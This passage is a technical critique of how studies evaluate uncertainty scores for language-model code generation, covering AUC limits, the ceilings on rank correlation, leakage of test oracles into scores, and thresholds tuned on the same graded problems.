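The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with three answers, the first two of them correct. Confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an AUC of 1. Replacing them with 0.009 and two values below one in a billion gives the same AUC, as long as the order stays the same.

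The AUC also doesn't depend on how common failures are, because every pair contains one solved and one unsolved problem. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of unsolved problems and wrongly flags 10% of solved ones. If half of 1,000 problems are unsolved, we get 300 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 86% of flags are right. If only 5% are unsolved, the AUC is the same, but we get 30 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 24% are right. Hanley and McNeil deliberately left out the mix of patients and the consequences of each kind of error, to judge the imaging method separately from decisions about its use.

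The AUC also averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. For example, two hypothetical scores could each rank the same 100 solved and 100 unsolved problems. Score X ranks 60 unsolved problems highest and scatters the other 40 unsolved problems randomly among the solved ones. Score Y ranks 60 solved problems lowest and scatters the other 40 solved problems randomly among the unsolved ones.

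| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unsolved problems caught when 5% of solved ones are flagged | 62% | 12.5% |
| Unsolved problems among the 60 with the lowest scores | about 17 | 0 |

X is much better than Y for flagging a few likely failures, but much worse for deciding which programs to accept without checking. A disagreement score is likely to resemble X, because problems on which the model consistently makes the same error get the same low scores as problems it solves.

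### Measures for a particular use

Several other measures fill these gaps. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate α describes a system that can tolerate only a few false alarms:

TPR at α = the highest TPR(t) over all thresholds t with FPR(t) ≤ α

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which studies how well such measures reflect a model's uncertainty, uses it alongside the AUC. It is noisy when there are few solved problems, since 5% of 40 problems is only two.

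The precision–recall curve brings in the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged problems that are unsolved, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. A common estimate of the area under this curve is

Average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold. A worthless score gets roughly the share of positives in the data instead of 0.5. In the eight-problem example, under "any of ten passes", the disagreement rate gets 0.59, compared with 0.375 for a worthless score, even though its AUC is exactly 0.50. The difference arises because this measure rewards the score heavily for putting H at the top.

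Precision–recall areas are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-14B, a baseline score had similar AUCs on the APPS interview problems (0.691) and HumanEval (0.715), but precision–recall areas of 0.414 and 0.941. The paper counts correct programs as positives, and the model solves a much larger share of HumanEval.

For selective generation, where a system returns a program only if its score is low enough, the natural measure is the risk–coverage curve. For a threshold t,

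Coverage(t) = problems accepted / all problems

Risk(t) = unsolved problems accepted / problems accepted

If we accept only A and F, the problems in the example with no disagreement, the coverage is 25% and the risk is 50%. Accepting all eight problems lowers the risk to 37.5%, so being selective increases the risk here. Without F, we could accept A and B at zero risk.

A paper may report the area under this curve or individual points on it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) gives the coverage at 20% risk and the risk at 80% coverage. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an area based on the accuracy of accepted answers, so a higher value is better.

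### Which class is positive?

Rathnasuriya and Yang treat failure as the positive class, as do He and colleagues, whereas *Code Is More Than Text* treats correctness as positive and ranks programs by confidence. This doesn't change the AUC, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves the same pairs correctly ranked. Reversing only one of them turns an AUC of 0.80 into 0.20.

The other measures do change when we switch the positive class from failure to correctness. A false positive is a solved problem that the system flags if failure is positive, but a wrong program that it accepts if correctness is positive. A false-positive rate of 5% can therefore mean a few needless checks in one paper and a few undetected bugs in another. In the eight-problem example, average precision falls from well above what an uninformative score would get to almost exactly that level (0.63 against 0.625)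 when we make the solved problems positive.

Researchers should also fix the direction of each score before they look at the labels. Otherwise they can flip any score with an AUC below 0.5, and a worthless score will always come out slightly above 0.5. Rathnasuriya and Yang report 136 AUCs for their 17 scores on four models and two benchmarks. Twenty are below 0.52, but none is below 0.50. That would be surprising if they had fixed every direction in advance, so some of the weakest results may come from flipped scores. By contrast, their AUCs for scores computed before the model writes any code go as low as 0.42.

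*Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) keeps the direction of each score fixed and reports several AUCs below 0.5 without flipping them. It also runs three simple checks on the evaluation code. A random score and a marker for answers the software could not parse both had AUCs near 0.5, and a score that copies the labels had an AUC of 1, as it should.

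## What does a rank correlation with the pass rate add, and when does it mislead?

Under the rule "any of ten passes", the AUC treats a problem the model solves once in ten tries the same as one it solves every time. A correlation between the uncertainty score and the pass rate accounts for how often the model solves each problem. Most studies of disagreement scores report this correlation, and some values are close to perfect, but even these can give very little information about the problems a model never solves.

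### Spearman and Pearson

Pearson's r, the straight-line correlation used earlier for pooled models, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it measures how consistently one variable falls as the other rises, whatever the shape of the curve. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and a useful uncertainty score should have a negative correlation with the pass rate.

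These are the ranks for the eight-problem example:

| Problem | Disagreement rate | Rank | Pass rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| B | 0.18 | 3 | 0.9 | 7 |
| C | 0.46 | 5 | 0.7 | 6 |
| D | 0.70 | 7 | 0.4 | 5 |
| E | 0.68 | 6 | 0.1 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0.32 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 0.80 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Putting the ranks into the formula gives ρ = −13/√(41.5 × 40) = −0.32. Without problem F, the consistent error, ρ is −0.68. Pearson's r on the original values is −0.41 with F and −0.73 without it.

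Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a problem's two ranks. *6.2 Spearman's Rho*, a page from an online statistics guide, notes that the shortcut matches the definition only when there are no ties. In this example, which has ties, the shortcut gives −0.28. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) warns that the usual estimates often fail on tied data, especially when many values are exactly zero, as disagreement scores often are. Ties can also make −1 unreachable. With the ties in this example, no arrangement of the eight problems could give a correlation below −0.97.

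The extra information in ρ comes from the problems that the model solves at least once. Under the "any of ten passes" label, the disagreement rate has an AUC of 0.50 and zero correlation with the yes-or-no label. But among the five solved problems, A to E, its ρ with the pass rate is −0.9, because only D and E are out of order. In this example, disagreement closely tracks how reliably the model solves the problems it can solve, but doesn't help identify which problems those are.

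Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ can differ considerably. For DSDE on LiveCodeBench with Claude Opus 4.5, He and colleagues report r = −0.61 and ρ = −0.46. On MBPP with GPT-4o-mini, ρ is the stronger correlation, at −0.60 against r = −0.43. Opus solves most of the LiveCodeBench problems, so many of its DSDE scores are probably close to zero. Ranking gives the small differences between those scores as much weight as large ones, whereas r mostly reflects the few problems with high scores.

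### The ceiling for a yes-or-no target

If the target is a yes-or-no label instead of a pass rate, ρ carries the same information as the AUC, mixed with the share of problems solved. Suppose n problems have scores without ties, ranked from 1 to n, and the model solves a share p of them. The average rank of the unsolved problems is then higher than that of the solved ones by n(AUC − ½). The correlation between the ranks and the label is this gap, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is about n/√12. This simplifies to

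|ρ| = |2·AUC − 1| × √(3p(1 − p))

If a model solves a fraction p of the problems, the rank correlation cannot exceed √(3p(1 − p)), even for a score that separates solved from unsolved problems perfectly (an AUC of 1). This limit is 0.87 when the model solves half the problems and 0.41 when it solves 94% of them.

The ceiling on the rank correlation rises when the target can take more distinct values. If groups of tied target values make up shares f₁, f₂ and so on of the problems, the ceiling for an untied score is √(1 − Σfᵢ³). This is 0.94 for three equal groups and 0.995 for ten. *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions* derives similar limits for Pearson's r, for several distributions and any number of categories.

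The formula explains an odd result from He and colleagues. DSDE's AUC is about as high for Claude Opus 4.5 as for the weaker models, but its ρ is clearly lower:

| Model | Share solved | AUC | ρ from the formula | Reported ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | −0.55 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.844 | −0.60 | −0.62 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

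The formula is only a rough guide here because the target, the share of tests that the first program passes, can take more than two values. It still accounts for most of the drop in ρ. Opus has a lower ρ mainly because it fails less often, and the score separates its successes from its failures about as well as it does for the other models.

### A correlation of −0.987

The strongest correlations in this literature come from *Code-MUE*, which samples 100 programs per problem and scores the problem by the von Neumann entropy of their agreement table. Across eight models and four benchmarks, its correlations range from −0.495 to −0.987 (GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval), and its AUCs range from 0.541 to 0.919. Its correlation is stronger than every baseline's in all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and its AUC is higher than every baseline's in 26 of them.

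The paper describes the target of its correlations as binary, namely whether the returned program passes all tests. GPT-4.1-mini passes 94% of the time on HumanEval, so the rank correlation there could not be stronger than −0.41 for a score with no ties. For any binary target and a score with no ties, the limit is −0.866, yet 13 of the paper's 32 correlations are stronger than that.

Ties could in principle raise the limit. Suppose ten of the 164 returned programs failed. To reach −0.987, all 154 successes would need the same score, and all ten failures would need higher ones. If the sampled programs for one success disagreed slightly, or if one failure tied with the successes, ρ would weaken to about −0.95. But if all the failures ranked above all the successes, so would the problems that the model never solves, and the AUC would be at least 0.94, which is higher than the 0.841 the paper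 reports.

The correlation was therefore almost certainly calculated with fractional pass rates, despite the paper's description. The paper's table of pass rates also supports this. GPT-4.1-mini's pass@1 is listed as 94.14%, which is 154.4 problems out of 164, so the figure must be an average over several programs per problem.

### Why the AUC stays uncertain

Under *Code-MUE*'s any-of-100 rule, GPT-4.1-mini leaves at most three HumanEval problems unsolved. Its pass@5 is 97.62%, which is 3.9 problems short of a perfect score, and each problem it never solves accounts for one full problem of that shortfall. With three unsolved problems, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.14, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1, or from slightly better than guessing to perfect. With fewer, the standard error is larger.

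The same calculation for the other models gives the last column of this table:

| Model, on HumanEval | Pass@1 | ρ | AUC | Unsolved problems, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.7% | −0.695 | 0.772 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | −0.788 | 0.684 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.5% | −0.829 | 0.712 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66.5% | −0.827 | 0.726 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | −0.870 | 0.638 | 19 |
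| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.6% | −0.962 | 0.780 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.9% | −0.985 | 0.919 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | −0.987 | 0.841 | 3 |

The correlation strengthens almost steadily as the pass rate rises, but the AUC does not. Qwen2.5-7B has a much stronger correlation than Mistral-7B but a lower AUC.

The trend in ρ is partly arithmetic. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the disagreement rate is 0.180 when the ten wrong programs all behave alike and 0.189 when they all differ. With 91 correct programs it lies between 0.164 and 0.171, and with 89 between 0.196 and 0.207. These ranges don't overlap, so the behaviour of the wrong programs cannot change the order of the problems. Among problems with at least 87 correct programs out of 100, ρ between the disagreement rate and the pass rate is therefore exactly −1, provided that the correct programs form one cluster and no wrong program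 joins it. Entropy gives more weight to scattered errors, which leaves more room for exceptions, but it follows the same pattern. A model that is right most of the time will therefore tend to show a very strong correlation.

A hypothetical benchmark of 164 problems shows how little the unsolved problems affect the rank correlation. The model solves 84 problems every time, with no disagreement among the sampled programs. It solves another 77 some of the time, and their uncertainty scores rank them in exact reverse order of pass rate. It never solves the last three. Each of these either has a higher score than every solved problem or is close to a consistent error, with a score just above those of the 84.

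| Unsolved problems with the highest scores | Unsolved problems close to a consistent error | ρ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.98 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.97 | 0.52 |

The second row nearly reproduces the published pair of numbers for GPT-4.1-mini. In the last row, the score is almost useless for finding unsolved problems, yet ρ is still −0.97 because all 164 problems contribute to it and 161 of them are in the right order relative to one another. Every pair that counts toward the AUC includes one of the three unsolved problems.

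*Code-MUE* reports an even more extreme case on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short buggy programs for the model to repair. GPT-4.1-mini has a ρ of −0.978 and an AUC of 0.742, but its pass@5 of 96.66% leaves room for only one unsolved problem. The AUC therefore depends on how that one problem's uncertainty ranks against the other 39. For the stronger models, the shortage of failures is a bigger difficulty than the benchmark's small size, which the paper gives as the reason for its weaker AUCs on QuixBugs.

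The results on 200 MBPP problems are more informative, although ρ is weaker. GPT-4.1-mini has a ρ of −0.870 and an AUC of 0.900, with up to 70 problems unsolved. The standard error of that AUC is about 0.03.

### When the same programs supply both numbers

*Code-MUE* uses the same 100 programs for the score and for the "solved" label. Wei and colleagues correlate the entropy of 12 programs with the average share of hidden tests that those 12 pass. Valentin and colleagues generate separate inputs for measuring incoherence and error, but measure both on the same ten programs.

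Both numbers then depend on the same cluster sizes. If a model happens to write one more correct program than usual, the pass rate goes up and the disagreement usually goes down. The correlation therefore reflects chance in the sampling as well as real differences between problems.

Computing the uncertainty score and the pass rate from the same programs can produce a perfect rank correlation even when all the problems are equally hard. Suppose every problem in a benchmark has a true pass rate of 0.8 and all wrong programs behave differently. We draw ten programs per problem and use the share outside the largest cluster as the uncertainty score. A problem that happens to get nine correct programs has a measured pass rate of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, while one that gets seven has a measured pass rate of 0.7 and a score of 0.3. The correlation is −1, although the measured pass rates differ only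 by chance.

The remedy is to compute the score from one batch of programs and the pass rate from another. This is what happens to Pearson's r in three such benchmarks:

| True pass rates | Same ten programs | Two separate batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Half 0.5, half 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.83 |

The rank correlation grows with the real differences between problems when uncertainty and pass rate are computed from separate batches of programs, but when both are computed from the same programs, it is the same whether the problems differ a lot or not at all.

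Using 100 programs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, particularly for ranks. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that all 100 programs pass, a 37% chance that 99 pass, and a 26% chance that 98 or fewer pass. When a strong model has many problems like this, their order when ranked by pass rate is mostly luck, and a score computed from the same programs will reproduce that order. This could explain some of the −0.987 correlation, but the published figures don't show how much.

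Computing the disagreement rate and the pass rate from the same programs can also make their correlation look weaker. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten and otherwise always makes the same mistake. In a sample of ten programs, one correct program gives a disagreement rate of 0.18, and two give 0.32. An extra correct program drawn by chance therefore raises both the pass rate and the disagreement, whereas a useful score should show less disagreement as the pass rate rises. Using the same programs should therefore inflate the correlation most on strong models, and it may understate the correlation on weak models with many consistent errors.

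A study can split the sample without generating more programs. With 100 programs per problem, it could compute the score from 50 and the pass rate from the other 50, then swap the halves and average the two correlations. The score would be noisier because it would use half as many programs.

Whether to calculate the uncertainty score and the pass rate from separate batches of programs depends on what we want to predict. Someone who has already drawn 12 programs and will use one of them wants to know how good those 12 are, so it is appropriate to calculate both from the same batch. Wei and colleagues test a system of this kind, which returns a program from the batch it scored. To find out whether a model can solve a problem, we need the score to predict the pass rate of new programs, which requires a second batch. That batch still won't expose a consistent error, because it will probably contain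 the same mistake.

### Noise in the pass rate

With separate batches, sampling noise makes the correlation weaker than the real relationship. If the noise is independent of the score, then

Observed r = r with the true pass rate × √R

R, the reliability of the measured pass rate, is the variance of the true pass rates divided by the variance of the measured ones.

In the benchmark with true pass rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the true variance is 0.01. With ten programs per problem, sampling adds 0.015 on average, so R is 0.01/0.025 = 0.4. Even a score that ranked the true pass rates perfectly would have a correlation of −0.63. The correlation would be −0.25 with one program per problem and −0.93 with 100. The correlation in the table is weaker, at −0.40, because the score there also comes from only ten programs.

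So part of the gap between two published correlations may come from the number of programs each study graded. He et al. grade only the first of their ten programs, which makes their target noisier than an average over many programs. A study with two batches can estimate R from the correlation between the batches' pass rates, then correct for the noise by dividing the correlation between uncertainty and pass rate by √R. The correction is exact for Pearson's r but approximate for Spearman's ρ.

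The estimate of ρ also depends on which problems are chosen. The bootstrap described earlier for the AUC can measure this uncertainty if it resamples whole problems. In a simulation with ordinal data, where ties are common, Ruscio found that bootstrap intervals usually covered the true ρ as well as or better than intervals from formulas. Wei and colleagues instead report p-values, many below 10⁻⁵⁰. These rule out a correlation of zero but don't measure how precisely ρ is estimated.

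### Ranking models and ranking problems

A correlation across models measures something different from a correlation across problems. Valentin and colleagues rank 16 models by the share of problems with any observed error, and again by the share on which DiffTrust finds any disagreement. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two is 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. It is positive because errors and disagreement rise together.

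Across problems, the correlation between incoherence and error averages only 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. It varies widely between models, ranging on HumanEval from 0.40 for Claude 4 Opus to 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The score can rank models accurately even if it misses most failures. Since disagreement implies an error on these benchmarks, the share of problems with disagreement is the share with errors multiplied by the detection rate. If DiffTrust detected exactly 10% of each model's errors, it would rank the models in the same order as the pass rate while missing the other 90%. Its actual detection rates vary and tend to be lower for stronger models, which makes their advantage look larger but mostly keeps the order.

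Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation against known answers. Their results support this for ranking these 16 models at one temperature. With so few models, a rough 95% interval for the rank correlation of 0.92 runs from 0.74 to 0.98. Incoherence also tends to fall at lower temperatures, so lowering a model's temperature could move it up the ranking without it solving more problems. At a temperature of zero, a model's sampled programs would show almost no disagreement, and it would rank near the top whatever its error rate.

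Pooling results from several models into one correlation mixes differences between models with differences between problems. Suppose one model has low scores and a pass rate of about 0.9 on every problem, and another has high scores and a pass rate of about 0.3. The pooled correlation will be strongly negative even if the score is unrelated to the pass rate within each model. To test whether a score finds the problems a model cannot solve, we need to compute the correlation for each model separately.

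## How does a held-out oracle leak back into the score?

The oracle can still influence the result when the uncertainty score doesn't use the expected outputs. People who write a benchmark's tests choose inputs that expose mistakes, and researchers often know the grades when they choose a setting or exclude a problem. The AUC can then be higher than a user without tests would get.

| Information | Does a user have it? | How disagreement scores use it |
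|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Yes | All of them use it to generate programs, and *Code-MUE* also uses it to generate inputs |
| Public examples, with outputs | Sometimes | Wei and colleagues discard programs that fail them in one application |
| The benchmark's test inputs, without outputs | Rarely | DiffTrust, SDE and DSDE mutate them to make probe inputs |
| Reference solution | Rarely | DiffTrust uses it only for grading |
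| Hidden expected outputs | No | They influence thresholds and other choices that researchers make after grading |

Some users have more than the problem statement. A team rewriting an old program can use the old version as a reference solution, and a company that logs requests has realistic inputs. A score that uses this information is fair for those users, but its AUC is not comparable with that of a score that uses only the problem statement.

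### Seed inputs from the benchmark

Valentin and colleagues had a good reason to start DiffTrust from the benchmark's inputs. The usual alternative is to ask a language model for the first inputs, and a model's programs might do better on inputs the same model wrote. Using the benchmark's inputs avoids giving any of their 16 models this advantage. But whoever wrote those inputs knew the right answer and probably had likely mistakes in mind.

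In the passenger problem, a program must count the people over 60. Suppose four of ten programs also count people who are exactly 60. A random list of three passengers aged 0 to 99 includes a 60-year-old about 3% of the time, so ten random lists have a 26% chance of exposing the difference. Now suppose one of the benchmark's three test inputs includes a 60-year-old, and half of that input's mutations leave that passenger unchanged. Ten mutated inputs then have an 84% chance of exposing the difference.

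Exposing more differences between programs can raise or lower the AUC. In the eight-problem example, the disagreement rate has an AUC of 0.50 under "any of ten passes". If the probe inputs miss the difference between the two clusters for problem G, which the model never solves, the AUC falls to 0.40. If they instead miss the one wrong program for problem B, the AUC rises to 0.53.

He et al. measured the overall effect for GPT-4o-mini. Their seed-free fuzzer infers each parameter's type from the function's interface or the problem's wording, then draws random values of that type. It never reads the benchmark's tests or reference solutions.

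| Benchmark | SDE with seeds | DSDE with seeds | SDE without | DSDE without | Fall in SDE | Fall in DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.787 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
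| HumanEval-X, C++ | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.087 | 0.081 |

The AUC falls in every row, but the scores retain between 71% and 94% of their advantage over guessing. For a developer without tests, the relevant AUC for DSDE on LiveCodeBench is 0.787 rather than the headline 0.844. This is still well above the 0.607 for a form of semantic entropy that asks a language model which programs are equivalent instead of running them. But DSDE's lead over SDE on LiveCodeBench shrinks from 0.018 to 0.001, so the advantage of comparing everything with the first program seems to depend on having the benchmark's inputs.

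The drop may overstate what a user would lose, because random values probably break a problem's rules more often than mutated test inputs do. A better generator could recover some of the difference. In *Code-MUE*, for example, a model writes the inputs, so no benchmark tests are needed. But a model that overlooks a case when writing programs may overlook it again when writing inputs. Bouchard and colleagues similarly warn that model-written tests may follow the same patterns as the model's own solutions.

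DiffTrust also links score and grade through their inputs. It generates one set to measure disagreement and another to measure error, but both sets are mutations of the same seeds. A mistake that these mutations never trigger counts as neither a disagreement nor an error. The detection rate of 69% on MBPP therefore covers only the mistakes that this kind of input can reveal. A study can avoid this link by taking its probe inputs and grading tests from different sources.

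### Hidden tests used for clustering

To count consistent errors, Wei and colleagues clustered programs by their outputs on the hidden tests. They compared these outputs only with one another, not with the expected outputs, but the clusters still separate passing programs from failing ones. Programs that pass every hidden test all give the same outputs, and a program that fails a test gives a different output on that test. Zero disagreement therefore means that either every program passes or every program fails. On a user's own probe inputs, a mix of passing and failing programs could also show zero disagreement.

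Using hidden tests is suitable for measuring how common consistent errors are, because the tests are demanding and weaker inputs would probably make these errors look even more common. It would be a flaw in a test of how well the score predicts correctness. Wei and colleagues avoid this flaw in their main experiments by having Qwen3-Coder-30B write the probe inputs.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is one of the seven models tested, and it writes the inputs for all of them. So when Qwen3-8B is tested, a larger model chooses the inputs used to check whether its programs disagree. The programs still come from Qwen3-8B, but inputs it wrote itself might not have exposed the same differences. To show that a model can estimate its own uncertainty, a study should have that model write the inputs from the problem statement alone. A user with access to the larger model might ask it to solve the problem instead of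 having it write inputs for Qwen3-8B's programs.

### Choices made with the grades in view

Expected outputs can also affect a result through the researchers' decisions. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) draw 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku and cluster them on inputs that GPT-4o writes. Their confidence score is the share of programs in the largest cluster. The system returns a program from that cluster if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. They report that the system answered 33 of 212 LiveCodeBench problems (15.6%) without an error.

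They tuned the threshold to accept no wrong answers on those same 212 problems, so the error rate had to be zero. On a new batch of 212 similar problems, we should expect about one wrong answer to exceed the threshold. The largest cluster was wrong on 104 of the original problems, so a new wrong answer has a 1 in 105 chance of scoring higher than all of them, and the new batch would contain about 104 wrong answers. Roughly 3% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, and in half of all such batches the threshold would accept at least one wrong answer.

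The remedy is to choose the threshold on some problems and test it on others. He and colleagues do this with five-fold cross-validation. When they allowed the system to accept at most 5% of the wrong programs, it accepted 6.4% on average in the held-out folds.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe started with 219 problems and dropped seven that accept several correct outputs. They found these by inspecting only the problems on which the largest cluster was wrong, so a similar problem on which the method succeeded would have stayed in. Dropping the seven raised the share of problems answered under a 2% error limit from 31.1% to the 36.8% reported in their main results. A fairer procedure would apply the exclusion rule to every problem before grading.

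On HumanEval, they also added a clarifying sentence to four problem statements for which the system had returned confident wrong answers. The model then solved all four with high confidence. This supports their view that the statements were ambiguous, but the people who wrote the new sentences could see what had gone wrong.

Leaving out a whole benchmark can also raise the reported AUCs. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their AUC comparison because some models solved so few of its problems. However, CodeLlama passed 75 BigCodeBench tasks and failed 1,065, which gives a standard error of 0.035 for an AUC near 0.5. The standard error is larger, 0.048, on HumanEval+, which they kept and where CodeLlama passed 56 tasks and failed 108. CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder were more confident on average in their wrong BigCodeBench programs than in their correct ones, so including the benchmark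 would probably have added some AUCs below 0.5.

Technical settings give researchers more chances to select a good result. DSDE's default time limit, 0.2 seconds, gave the best of three AUCs, 0.023 above the next best, which is more than DSDE's lead over SDE. He and colleagues fitted new crash penalties on 80% of the problems and tested them on the rest, and the AUC changed by at most about 0.01. But the AUCs they list for the default penalties match those for the full benchmark, so they seem to have compared results on all 1,055 problems with results on about 211. The standard error with 211 problems is about 0.03, so the comparison can't show whether the penalties matter. *Code Is More Than Text* combines three kinds of uncertainty with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Researchers should choose such weights on problems they don't use for the final AUC.

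The choice of grading rule can also favor a method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows this in question answering by deliberately picking the grading function that most improves a given method's ranking. In code generation, researchers could do the same by switching between "any of ten passes" and "at least half pass".

### The best of many scores

How much luck adds to the best of many scores depends on the number of scores and the size of the benchmark. If we test k worthless and independent scores on u unsolved and s solved problems, the best AUC is on average about

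0.5 + mₖ × √[(u + s + 1) / (12us)]

where mₖ is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five scores, 1.79 for 17 and 2.25 for 50. These are the results for a benchmark of 164 problems, the size of HumanEval:

| Worthless scores tried | Model solves 50% | Model solves 80% | Model solves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
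| 17 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Choosing a score's direction after seeing the labels adds to the effect. Even a single worthless score then averages 0.54 when the model solves half of the problems.

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 scores that use generated programs. On HumanEval+, the best score for each of the four models has an AUC between 0.63 and 0.68. The best of 17 worthless scores would reach 0.59 to 0.60 by chance. That estimate overstates the effect because it treats the scores as independent, and many are closely related. We can check for luck more directly by picking each model's best score on HumanEval+ and looking up the same score in their MBPP+ results.

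| Model | Best AUC on HumanEval+ | Same score on MBPP+ | Best AUC on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.670 | 0.568 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.632 | 0.585 | 0.696 |
| OpenCoder | 0.640 | 0.519 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.681 | 0.546 | 0.629 |

On MBPP+, the scores chosen in advance average 0.55, while those chosen afterwards average 0.65. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the benchmarks. But a user who cannot grade programs has to choose a score in advance, so the lower average is the better guide. The lower average also supports Rathnasuriya and Yang's conclusion that none of these scores is reliable across models and benchmarks.

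### Invalid inputs

Keeping the oracle out of the score means that nothing ensures the probe inputs obey the problem's rules. Subtracting 10 from an input of 5 gives a negative number, which the problem may not allow. Swapping two elements of a sorted list leaves it unsorted, and a binary search and a linear search that agree on every sorted list may then return different answers. A disagreement score counts this as uncertainty, although both programs are correct.

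The digit problem that He and colleagues use to explain semantic distance seems to be such a case. Two of the ten programs crash on negative numbers, but the eight that pass the tests mishandle them too. They treat the minus sign as an extra digit, so they turn −523 into 5555. Since these eight pass every test, the tests almost certainly contain no negative numbers, and all ten programs may be correct. If so, the problem's uncertainty score comes entirely from invalid inputs.

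The crash rates on LiveCodeBench suggest that invalid inputs are common. GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs crashed in 21% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5's in 20%, although Opus solves far more of the problems. If faulty programs caused most of the crashes, Opus should have had far fewer. All ten programs crashed on 10% to 15% of the inputs, depending on the model.

*Code-MUE* tries boundary values, including the largest integer Python uses as a list index. If a problem limits n to 1,000, a correct program that loops n times will time out on that value. *Code-MUE* never counts two timeouts as agreement, so one such input in 20 would give 100 identical, correct programs an uncertainty score of 0.09. That is almost double the 0.0485 it gave the even-digits problem, where every program was wrong.

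Invalid inputs affect both the grades and the scores in DiffTrust. It measures error by comparing each program with the reference solution on mutated inputs, and Valentin and colleagues do not describe removing invalid ones. A correct program counts as wrong if it handles an invalid input differently from the reference solution. If the model's other programs handle that input as the reference solution does, the input also raises the disagreement. Invalid inputs may therefore account for some of the correlation between error and disagreement, and for some of the high error rates on MBPP.

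Symbolic execution has the same problem. Wei and colleagues note that someone usually has to specify the valid inputs by hand, or the search may try cases such as an array with a negative length. A language model could write an input checker based on the limits in the problem statement, but an overly strict checker would remove valid edge cases. Keeping only the inputs that the reference solution accepts would be more reliable, but the score would then depend on the oracle again.

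### Problems with several valid outputs

Correct programs can also disagree on valid inputs if the problem accepts more than one output. Suppose a task accepts the output list in any order, and half of a model's correct programs return it in ascending order and half in descending order. The disagreement rate is 0.5, which is higher than for problem C in the eight-problem example, where three of ten programs are wrong.

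The effect on the AUC depends on the grader. If the grader accepts every valid output, a solved problem gets a high uncertainty score, which lowers the AUC. If the grader accepts only one order, it wrongly fails half of the programs, and the problem may then count as unsolved, in which case its high uncertainty score raises the AUC.

The usual remedy is to leave such problems out. LiveCodeBench aims to do this, yet Ravuri and Amarasinghe still found seven of them among 219 problems. They inspected only the problems on which the largest cluster was wrong, so there may have been more.

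On BigCodeBench, He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which conditions in the task's specification they satisfied. For GPT-4o-mini, DSDE had an AUC of 0.668 and a rank correlation of −0.335. With 1,140 problems, an AUC this far above 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper does not say where the conditions come from. If someone wrote them from the task description alone, a user could do the same. If they came from the benchmark's tests or reference solutions, the clusters would depend on the oracle, much as they do with hidden test inputs. The AUC can't show which source was used, because even clusters based on the hidden tests would not identify the correct cluster. Publishing the conditions and the procedure for writing them would let others check.

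Grouping by conditions also loses information. Two wrong programs that break the same condition in different ways end up in the same cluster, so errors look more consistent than they are. If the conditions are too weak, wrong programs can also end up in the correct programs' cluster.

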